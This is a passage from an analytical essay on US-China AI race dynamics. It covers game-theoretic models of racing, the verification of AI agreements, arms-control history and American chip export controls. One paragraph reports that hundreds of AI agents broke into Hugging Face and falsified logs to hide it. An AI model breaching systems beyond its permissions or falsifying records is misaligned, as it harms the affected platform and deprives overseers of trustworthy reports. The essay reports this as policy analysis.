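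A laggard could also try to stop the leader by force, an option that neither model includes. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller compares the position of Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss with that of Japan's leaders in 1941, who started a disastrous war because they thought that waiting was worse. He and two colleagues have also written that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry if the leader's industry suffered more. Threatening to destroy Chinese data centres in return might therefore not deter China from attacking American ones.

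People playing the roles of governments and companies in simulation games have run into the same problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report that cooperation was a major challenge, and that a state might attack a leading rival whose companies neglected safety. They saw the best prospects where players recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on treaties with robust verification. Players don't risk losing a real country, so the games are better evidence of which situations tempt people to attack than of how often governments would.

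### More players and repeated choices

Restraint is usually harder with more developers. A state in a stag hunt has to trust all the others. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%. Leaving small developers out of an agreement is reasonable only while they cannot build superintelligence themselves. A two-player model may be a fair simplification while the necessary chips and researchers are concentrated in the United States and China, and while each government can control its own companies. If training became much cheaper, neither condition would hold for long.

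Repeated choices can encourage cooperation, since a state that cheats may face retaliation later. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which is about companies, points out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt for this reason. But if both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

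Nobody knows which round of the race to AGI will be the last, so Abraham and colleagues model AGI's arrival as random. They consider an agreement under which both countries race forever once either has cheated. In the first table above, cheating is worth 7.5 if AGI arrives before the rival responds. If it does not, both countries race and the cheater can expect only 6. Keeping the agreement is worth 7. So cheating is the better choice only if the chance that AGI arrives before the response is above two thirds, even though a single round of this game is a prisoner's dilemma.

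That calculation leaves out what the countries earn from AI before AGI arrives. If racing brings better products and weapons in the meantime, the temptation to race grows. Abraham and colleagues find that if AGI is distant enough, cooperation can last as long as both countries earn more before then when both are careful than when both race. It is unclear whether they would, since slower development reduces waste and accidents but also delays useful technology.

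Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his basic game, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each ends up sabotaging the other. Repeated play makes their rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of striking first. He finds conditions that could support cooperation only when he adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse or misalignment. His result is compatible with the more hopeful one, because the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the victim will still be able to retaliate, and a weapon that could disable the victim in the first round would prevent that.

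### What inspectors could check and what a cheat would gain

In a stag hunt, verification only has to reassure each state that the other is keeping the agreement. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can be far from perfect, and that states might need little enforcement, because neither would want to break an agreement that it expected the other to keep. This holds if both governments are in a stag hunt. But neither can see the other's estimate of the danger, so a treaty also has to work against a government with a low estimate, which would sign and then cheat.

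The worked example can be extended to estimate how reliable inspections would have to be. Suppose a state that cheats is either caught early enough for both states to race on equal terms, or not caught in time and left to race alone. With C = 1 and W = 1, it gets 0.28 if caught, 0.57 if not and 0.50 if it keeps the agreement. Inspections would deter it if they caught cheating early enough in about a quarter of cases. If the state considered defeat as bad as catastrophe, so that C was 0, it would expect to gain more from cheating, and inspections would have to succeed in about 72% of cases.

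Satellites can spot very large data centres, whose power use is also hard to hide, but satellites can't show what the computers inside are doing. Katzke and Futerman would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips, so that anyone cheating would have to evade several methods at once.

Inspections can also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for this reason. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's other forces, because the nuclear industry is largely separate from them, but inspectors of AI models would probably need to see algorithms and training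 data.

Katzke and Futerman accept most of this for AI in general but think a project to build superintelligence would be different. It would need the largest data centres, which a state could keep separate from the computers its armed forces use. But companies now use their largest data centres to train the models they sell, so an inspector could confirm that a training run was enormous without knowing whether it was a step towards superintelligence or a commercial product. A workable limit might have to cover both, which would deprive both countries of useful technology. If developers learned to spread training over many small sites, even the size of a run would be hard to check.

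Governments can make a technology easier to verify. American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets were at first deployed in the same way. By the 1970s both countries kept missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space agencies launched rockets from above ground and designed them to carry heavy loads. Vaynman and Volpe use this case to show that policy can separate military from civilian technology, even when officials adopt it for other reasons. For AI, governments could restrict large training runs to registered sites, so that any large run elsewhere would be a violation whatever its purpose.

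Inspectors should also avoid the problem that Armstrong and colleagues identified. They could report whether a country had kept its training runs below an agreed size without saying how capable its models were. Each side would then learn whether the other had complied, but not whether their models were almost equally capable.

Inspectors also have to catch a country that cheats before it gains a decisive lead, and they might have only weeks to do so if AI systems already did most AI research. If the agreement stopped both countries well before AI reached that point, a country that cheated would have to do years of work in secret. An early limit therefore needs less intrusive inspections than a late one, but governments would have to accept it before they had much evidence of the danger.

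## What happened with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

In 1946 governments had a chance to limit atomic weapons early, because only the United States had them. They failed, and people who think an AI race is unavoidable often cite that failure. But governments later banned biological and chemical weapons, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than American leaders once feared.

### International control of atomic energy

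A structural realist would have predicted the failure, expecting the United States to keep its bombs until it was sure nobody else could build any, and the Soviet Union to build its own as fast as it could. A constructivist would have been less certain in 1945, since the two countries had just won a war as allies and their leaders were still deciding how to view each other. Someone who studied domestic politics in the two states would have watched Congress, the American army and Stalin.

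*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a 1946 plan for international control of nuclear technology. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power authority, completed the plan in March. Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers had written most of it. The committee and its advisers thought inspections alone could not stop a determined cheat, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

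The plan was a clever answer to the problem of relative gains, but it still depended on trust. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it relied on openness and Soviet-American cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan. He demanded swift punishment of violators, possibly by atomic attack, and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities and end with the United States giving up its bombs.

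Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He objected that Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. Wallace and others also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could only threaten war, which they could do under any voting rules.

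The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the United States destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty, with each country punishing violations under its own laws. Historians think he did not expect the Americans to accept. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 forum post, negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer had imagined.

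Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better offer would have succeeded. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb, and Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in his country anyway. After Hiroshima, he had committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials did not want to give up the bomb either, because they wanted it to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe.

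The case therefore supports structural realism, but it does not show that the balance of power alone determined the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe list some circumstances in which control might have been possible. Two of them, equal military strength and a successful American strike on the Soviet programme, concern the balance of power. Two others concern who governed and what they believed. Stalin might have died in 1945 and had more accommodating successors, or leaders might have feared an arms race much more.

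One of the beliefs was mistaken. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was far too backward to copy the bomb soon, and compared the Soviet Union and the United States to an oxcart and an automobile. In 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that others could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one. If more officials had believed Bush and Conant, they would have had a stronger reason to trade the American monopoly for something while it lasted.

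### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

A structural realist would expect a threatened state that can build nuclear weapons to do so unless an ally protects it. A constructivist would expect states to abstain once they believed that respectable countries do not acquire such weapons. Etel Solingen gave a domestic explanation in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), arguing that governments that rely on trade and foreign investment to stay in power tend to avoid nuclear weapons because acquiring them would frighten trading partners and investors, while inward-looking governments find them more tempting.

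The treaties of the 1960s fit the realist account quite well. The partial test ban of 1963 covered tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It reduced the fallout that had frightened voters, but both superpowers went on testing underground for decades. A realist would expect powerful states to favour a treaty that keeps everyone else weaker, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons. Other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The five also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but all of them still have nuclear weapons.

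The reasons countries such as Sweden and South Korea agreed not to build nuclear weapons are less obvious. Great Decisions (2026) calls the arrangement "a voluntary act of concerted national self-restriction" that members keep because they feel safer with it than without it. "Voluntary" somewhat overstates it, since the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard in the 1970s to end their weapons work. Fuhrmann (2026) suggests another motive, that a country may deter attacks just by being able to build a bomb. If so, some of the countries that agreed have given up less than it seems.

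The collapse of the Soviet Union left Soviet nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In 1993 Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should have a nuclear deterrent and was unlikely to hand its weapons to Russia, the state it feared most. By 1996 all three countries had transferred theirs to Russia. In *Structure Amid Change*, Budjeryn (2026) attributes this to the norm against proliferation and existing arms control agreements, which influenced which options governments saw as legitimate.

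Russia then invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. Mearsheimer had wrongly predicted that Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons, but many Ukrainians now agree with him that it should have. The case is also some evidence for long-run determination, though not conclusive, because Ukraine never had the missiles' launch codes, and trying to take control of them in the 1990s might have led to sanctions or an attack. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference, an article in The Loop, a political science blog, described the treaty as "still alive, but under strain".

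The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the superpowers themselves to two sites each for shooting down incoming missiles, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one. The treaty was meant to leave both countries vulnerable, so that neither could hope to strike first and survive the retaliation. The United States stayed in the treaty under six presidents, until George W. Bush withdrew in 2002.

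Defensive realists can explain the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because both sides expected interceptors to provoke the other into building more missiles. They can also explain its end, since by 2002 Russia was too weak for most American officials to worry about its response. Domestic politics mattered too. Republicans had wanted missile defence since Reagan proposed it in 1983, and Bush's opponent in the 2000 election, Al Gore, would probably have tried to amend the treaty instead. It is encouraging for anyone who hopes for a limit on AI that rivals kept such a treaty for thirty years, through several crises, but the stronger side left once it no longer needed the weaker side's restraint.

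### Weapons that states had and did not use

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though several have thought about it. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) describes how Eisenhower's government seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and how in 1961 advisers gave Kennedy a Berlin crisis plan whose last phase was general nuclear war.

Realists usually explain this restraint by deterrence. Waltz came to regard nuclear weapons as "the best peace-keeping weapons the world has ever known" (quoted in E-International Relations). But deterrence should protect only countries that can retaliate or have an ally that will. Nina Tannenwald (*The Nuclear Taboo*, 2007) pointed out that the United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons against North Vietnam and, in 1991, against Iraq. She argued that American leaders had come to see using them as wrong in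 itself, partly because of public protest and the disapproval of other countries.

Realists reply that nuclear weapons would have been of little use in either war. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that there were few good targets for them in the jungles of Vietnam, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the Soviet Union gave the other side nuclear weapons. In 1991 the United States was winning easily without them. These cases therefore don't show whether a taboo or a calculation held the United States back, because both would have led to the same decision. A better test would be a war that a nuclear power was losing to a country that could not retaliate, with a target that only nuclear weapons could destroy.

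Surveys come closer to such a test, though the people surveyed don't have to decide whether to use the weapons. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that most Americans they polled would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. If there is a taboo, it seems to restrain officials more than voters.

Richard Price, a constructivist, pointed out in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that governments agreed in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread poisonous gas, before anyone had such shells. Germany got round the wording in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders, and gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. But Price argued that the ban still mattered because it marked gas as a separate and dishonourable kind of weapon, although high explosives killed far more people. Diplomats could build on that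 idea when they banned the use of gas again in 1925.

Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Realists can easily explain this, because both had large stocks and feared retaliation. Jeffrey Legro gave a domestic explanation in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), arguing that armies prepared badly for gas because it did not suit the kind of war they planned to fight. The taboo against gas was not absolute, since British commanders intended to spray it on the beaches if the Germans landed in 1940.

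The states that did use gas mostly chose victims who could not retaliate with gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Iraq against Iran and its own Kurds, and Syria against areas that rebels held. Deterrence explains this pattern better than the taboo does, but deterrence alone does not explain why governments later destroyed the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession as well as use and provides for inspections, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared. Masks and protective suits had made gas much less useful against a modern army, so the strongest states lost little by giving it up, and the taboo probably helped to make it illegal.

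### The biological weapons ban

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and became the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons.

Nixon had a realist reason to give up biological weapons, although an offensive realist would not expect a superpower to disarm alone during a rivalry. He told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germs also offered poorer countries a cheap way to kill many people, so the United States, which had the most expensive weapons, would gain if every country gave up biological ones. Domestic politics determined the timing. Nerve gas from an army test had killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968, members of Congress were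 asking questions, and opponents of the Vietnam War objected to the army's use of tear gas and herbicides.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, though American officials suspected a leak. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

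Realists often cite the Soviet biological weapons programme as proof that states cheat when nobody can catch them. The United States could also have cheated, but as far as anyone knows it did not. The two countries were in nearly the same position. Both had enough nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so if germ weapons were useless to one, they should have been useless to the other. The difference in their behaviour probably had domestic causes. Soviet generals and scientists ran their programme without a free press or an elected legislature to expose them. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later defected, said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same thing.

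The case also comes close to the kind of agreement that would count against Mearsheimer's theory, since the United States fell far behind in germ weapons for about twenty years and was no less secure at the end. Mearsheimer could reasonably answer that such weapons had never mattered much to the balance of power, but that answer would not apply to superintelligence.

### Why shared dangers do not override rivalry

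Biological and nuclear weapons were a danger to everyone. The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so seldom take extraordinary action against such dangers. Wæver and Buzan use "securitisation" to mean presenting a threat as a reason for exceptional measures. Governments readily do this with threats to the nation. Sears studied "macrosecuritisation", in which the threat is to all of humanity.

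According to the dissertation abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the result depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. No world body has the authority to speak and act for humanity, so the great powers have to do so together. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears argued that national security and self-help make little sense once each country's survival depends on the others. Herz and Morgenthau had said much the same about nuclear weapons.

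Sears's explanation fits 1946 very well. But great powers can agree on one danger while competing over almost everything else. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Substitutes were becoming available, and neither army needed the chemicals. So rivalry itself may matter less than whether the solution would weaken one rival. Sears also needs a way to tell whether great powers agree on a danger before the outcome is known, or his theory will merely restate the outcome.

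Some scholars look for the cause in how officials think. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992 and found that policymakers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalise" such threats, treating them as a permanent condition instead of a problem to solve. Lewis Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the routine of nuclear deterrence gives states a secure sense of who they are, which makes deterrence hard to abandon.

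Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. One reason he gives in his summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its dangers. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered them. By the time most people understood the danger, armies, alliances and budgets depended on the bomb. Rabitz describes the same problem for international agreements on new technology generally.

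The other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but much worse. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president faces only about a 4% chance of one during a four-year term, and enjoys the benefits of deterrence in the meantime. Over a century the chance is 63%. Each generation can therefore accept a risk that looks sensible for itself and leave most of the danger to later generations. Rendall does not think voters make this calculation. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war might well kill them, but few named it as one of their country's biggest problems, because it seemed distant and they felt they could do nothing about it. American voters seem to have a fairly similar attitude to AI.

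Rendall says that we will use the weapons sooner or later, but this is true only if the yearly risk does not keep falling, and nobody knows whether it is falling. If the risk began at 1% and fell by a twentieth every year, the total risk over all future time would be about 18%.

He is cautious about extending the argument to AI. The danger of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons do, whereas many people expect the danger from superintelligence to pass once engineers learn to control it. He doubts that engineers will solve the problem once and for all. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company that cares mainly about the near future will always be tempted to climb one more.

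### How far the cases carry over to AI

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually mean that both could upset the balance of power and endanger everyone. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars value the analogy for this reason, although they know AI has many more uses. The comparison is a weaker guide to what governments could do about the danger.

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, groups AGI with the internet, radio and automation, which do no physical damage until someone connects them to something else. She argues that governments have signed treaties on weapons whose tests, numbers or use they could observe, but have managed only informal cooperation on information technologies. She exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since the international rules on radio frequencies are binding, and governments banned biological weapons even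 though the laboratories that make them are very hard to spot. But the Soviet Union broke that ban for two decades, and AI development is also hard to detect. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments could honestly disagree about who was ahead.

The civilian value of AI is a more serious obstacle. In the 1940s nobody knew whether atomic energy would ever make money, while AI is already a large industry. The Biological Weapons Convention avoided this problem by banning a purpose rather than the science, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Governments could ban particular military uses of AI in the same way, but this would do little about loss of control, because a commercial system could escape as easily as a military one.

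Private ownership also makes AI different from the early atomic bomb. In 1946 Truman could offer to give up American bombs because his government owned them all. A president who promised to slow AI would have to make companies comply, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect companies to push the science forward whatever governments do. The chemical industry is a more encouraging case. American chemical companies helped to write the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules and lobbied the Senate to approve it in 1997, partly because the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Companies may support a limit that costs them little and disadvantages competitors outside it, but they may not accept a limit on their best product.

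Most of these agreements took a long time to reach. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and almost a century passed between the first ban on gas shells and a ban on possessing chemical weapons. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, officials may have at most a few years to reach an agreement. Unilateral decisions can be much quicker. Nixon's government reviewed and renounced its biological weapons programme in about six months.

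Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, extra bombs add little to its security, which is one reason the superpowers could agree on limits. They see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful, a difference that may matter more than speed. On the other hand, they judged in 2021 that the great powers had less to fight over than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and knew far more about each other.

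The danger that AI poses to its own developer has no close nuclear equivalent. A bomb mostly endangers its owner by provoking an enemy, so a government that fears nuclear war can make itself safer by waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula. A nuclear first strike is worth considering only if the prize is at least

V = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, D is the damage if it does not, and I is the cost of acting. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 0.5, the prize has to be worth 102. If D doubles, it has to be worth 202. The more terrible the war would be, the stronger the case for waiting.

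The paper argues that fear of the technology does not hold states back in an AGI race. A state that waits does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because its rival may cause one anyway, and once the rival has built an AGI that it controls, the state cannot retaliate. This argument assumes that the rival would continue even if the state waited and that AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence, which Fearon disputes. If either assumption is wrong, fear can still restrain states.

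Biological weapons are the nearest precedent for a weapon that endangers its maker, and they are not a reassuring one. The leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens. Soviet leaders knew what had happened, but they hid it from their people and their rivals and went on making anthrax, and the programme continued for at least another ten years. An accident with AI might frighten a government more if it were much larger or if everyone could see it.

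## What the United States and China have done about AI

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Unlike the Soviet anthrax leak, this accident became public within days. In late September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about dangerous AI incidents, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. The break-in may have encouraged the agreement, but Trump and Xi were going to meet anyway, so it is hard to know how much the break-in mattered.

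The years since October 2022 offer a test of how far the structure of the international system determines AI policy. Throughout this period, the United States led in AI, China followed closely, both had nuclear weapons, and no authority stood above them. If a government reversed its policy while these facts hardly changed, structure alone cannot explain the reversal. The test is rough because officials act on their beliefs about the balance of power, and the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 changed those beliefs. Structure may still explain the policies that stayed the same.

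### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a leading AI model, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that combined great processing power with very fast links to other chips. The department would normally refuse these licences. It also restricted sales of the machines China would need to make such chips itself.

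Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking. The United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, he said, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Few official speeches fit structural realism better, because Sullivan treated the lead itself as the goal. In Grieco's formula for relative gains, his position implies a high k, the coefficient for how much a state cares about gaps in gains. Commercial interest doesn't explain the rules, because Nvidia lost sales in one of its largest markets as a result.

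The structure of the international system does less to explain why the change came in 2022, since China had not suddenly caught up. Beliefs and a recent example probably determined the timing. Some of Biden's advisers were worried about advanced AI when they took office, and Sullivan said that the export controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown how powerful such measures could be.

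Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its banned A100 chip with slower links to other chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap with a new measure, which multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that scored 4,800 or more required a licence. The A800 scores the same as the A100, 312 × 16 = 4,992, because the measure does not include link speed.

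Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only 148 × 16 = 2,368. But the measure also did not account for memory, and the H20 could move data in and out of memory faster than the much more powerful H100, which China could not buy. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model, so the H20 was more useful to Chinese companies than its score suggested.

### Three reversals in 2025

In January 2025, a week before Trump took office, Biden's government issued the "diffusion rule", which would have limited sales of advanced chips to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could have bought almost as many as they liked. Most other countries would have had a cap, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have got none. The rule was partly meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries.

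Trump's government repealed the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, complaining that it insulted dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. Nvidia had lobbied hard against the rule, and Trump was touring the Gulf that week, where he announced plans for a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi. A realist could defend either policy. Biden's officials wanted to keep chips from leaking to China, while Trump's wanted other countries to build on American technology before Huawei, the Chinese chip and telecoms company, could supply them. Both were trying to stay ahead of China, so that rivalry doesn't explain why one policy replaced the other. Nvidia's lobbying and Trump's interest in Gulf investment explain more.

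The H20 chip is a cleaner test, because the same president restricted its sale to China and then agreed to allow it. In April 2025 Trump's government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down.

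The best realist explanation for the H20 decision is that China had found a way to retaliate. In April it began to require licences for exports of several rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, and within weeks shortages had stopped work at a Ford factory in Chicago. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 decision was part of the deal over magnets. This explanation is quite convincing, but it does not rest on a shift in the distribution of capabilities. China had dominated rare earths for decades, and Trump's tariffs made it more willing to use that dominance.

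Lutnick also argued that Chinese developers should become addicted to American technology. That would be a strategic reason to sell the chips, and Nvidia made the same argument. The 15% payment is harder to explain by strategy, because giving the Treasury a share would not reduce any risk the sale posed to the country.

In December Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chips if the government received 25% of the proceeds. By the Commerce Department's measure, the H200 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. Under the formal rule, issued in January 2026, the department would consider each application on its merits, and Nvidia's sales to China were capped at half the number of chips it sold to American customers.

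No shift in the balance of power explains so large a change. American developers were still short of computing power, and every H200 in China would have narrowed the gap between the two countries, though a realist might say that the United States could safely sell the H200 because it had better chips by then. Nvidia wanted the sales, and Trump wanted good relations with Xi before visiting Beijing. He had talked of discussing Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line, with Xi in October 2025, but senior officials dissuaded him, according to the Wall Street Journal.

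That last episode suggests that structure did push the United States strongly to keep a lead over China. Biden and Trump disagreed about which chips China could have, but neither let it buy the best. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get through the licence system, according to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, in a CNBC interview described in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The pressure lasted through a change of president and a great deal of lobbying, but it allowed very different opinions about how large the lead had to be.

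The H200 decision is also evidence of what Trump's government believed about AI. A government that put the winner's advantage (W in the racing model of Roussel and colleagues) close to its maximum would be unlikely to sell its rival better chips for a quarter of the proceeds. Either Trump's government did not expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, or it thought the sales would hold back the Chinese chip industry enough to justify them. Bessent seems to hold something like the second view, since he says American companies have to keep their lead and calls that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

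### The chips that China did not buy

Chinese companies then bought very few H200s. Eight months after Trump's announcement, Nvidia still assumed no data centre revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter. In November 2026 Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and said that the Chinese were trying to build their own range of chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

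In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors in its H20 chip, and officials discouraged companies from using it. In January 2026, Reuters reported that the authorities had told customs agents not to let Nvidia's H200 chips into China, although they later allowed some purchases.

At first sight this is strong evidence against a Chinese race to superintelligence, because a government that expected the contest to end within a few years should want every good chip it could get. But it fits a longer rivalry well. Waltz argued that states under anarchy try to reduce their dependence on others, and Chinese officials had just watched Washington ban, allow and tax the same chip within five months. If they expect the rivalry to last for decades, it makes sense to accept slower progress now in return for a chip industry that the United States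 cannot shut down.

Low orders may also understate China's use of foreign computing power, because Chinese companies could rent chips in data centres abroad. In the week of the November interview, the Commerce Department restricted chips for overseas data centres where Chinese companies might rent them, as UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reports. Officials would have had little reason to do so if no Chinese companies were renting chips there.

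This tightening came less than a year after the opening for the H200, under the same president. A realist can say that the government had noticed a gap in the controls and closed it. But UDN reports a controversy over espionage allegations around Nvidia, and differences between Bessent and Lutnick over chip controls, though Bessent played these down. So the timing again had at least partly domestic causes.

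### Two national plans

In July 2025 the two governments published plans for AI within three days of each other. *Winning the Race*, Trump's AI Action Plan, promoted deregulation, new data centres, and exports of complete packages of American AI to friendly countries. It also called for better enforcement of the chip controls and for efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Its less well-known provisions supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government testing of leading models for national security risks.

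China published an *Action Plan for Global AI Governance* at a conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Xi Jinping had already put forward a set of principles on AI governance in 2023 that emphasised equal rights for developing countries. At home, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025 concentrates on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. It set targets of 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

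A realist would say that the two countries' diplomacy differs because the United States leads in AI and dislikes rules that might slow it down, while China is behind and likes rules, especially if it can help write them through an organisation based in Shanghai. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The explanation is plausible, but it would also have predicted that Biden's government would refuse to sign international statements on AI safety, when in fact it signed several.

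The difference in economic strategy is harder to explain by the structure of the international system. China had fewer advanced chips, which gave it a reason to get more value from modest models in factories, hospitals and offices. But the American economy would also gain from wider use of AI, and a country that is behind could just as reasonably put all its chips into one large project, as the Soviet Union did with scarce uranium in the 1940s.

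People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine" expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work and speed up science and growth without overturning the existing order among states. Chinese official documents mostly fit the replacement doctrine. American policy has contained elements of both, since Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins fits the dominance doctrine, but his chip sales make sense only under the replacement doctrine.

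### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is in such a race, and so does Colin Kahl, who was in charge of policy at the Pentagon under Biden, in his essay *The Myth of the AI Race*. The official documents and the missing chip orders support this view, as does the behaviour of Chinese companies, which have kept publishing many of their strongest models for anyone to download. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would probably have stopped this, because it lets American companies study Chinese methods.

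Investment follows the same pattern. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years. Amazon spent more than twice that in 2025 alone, although its figure includes warehouses.

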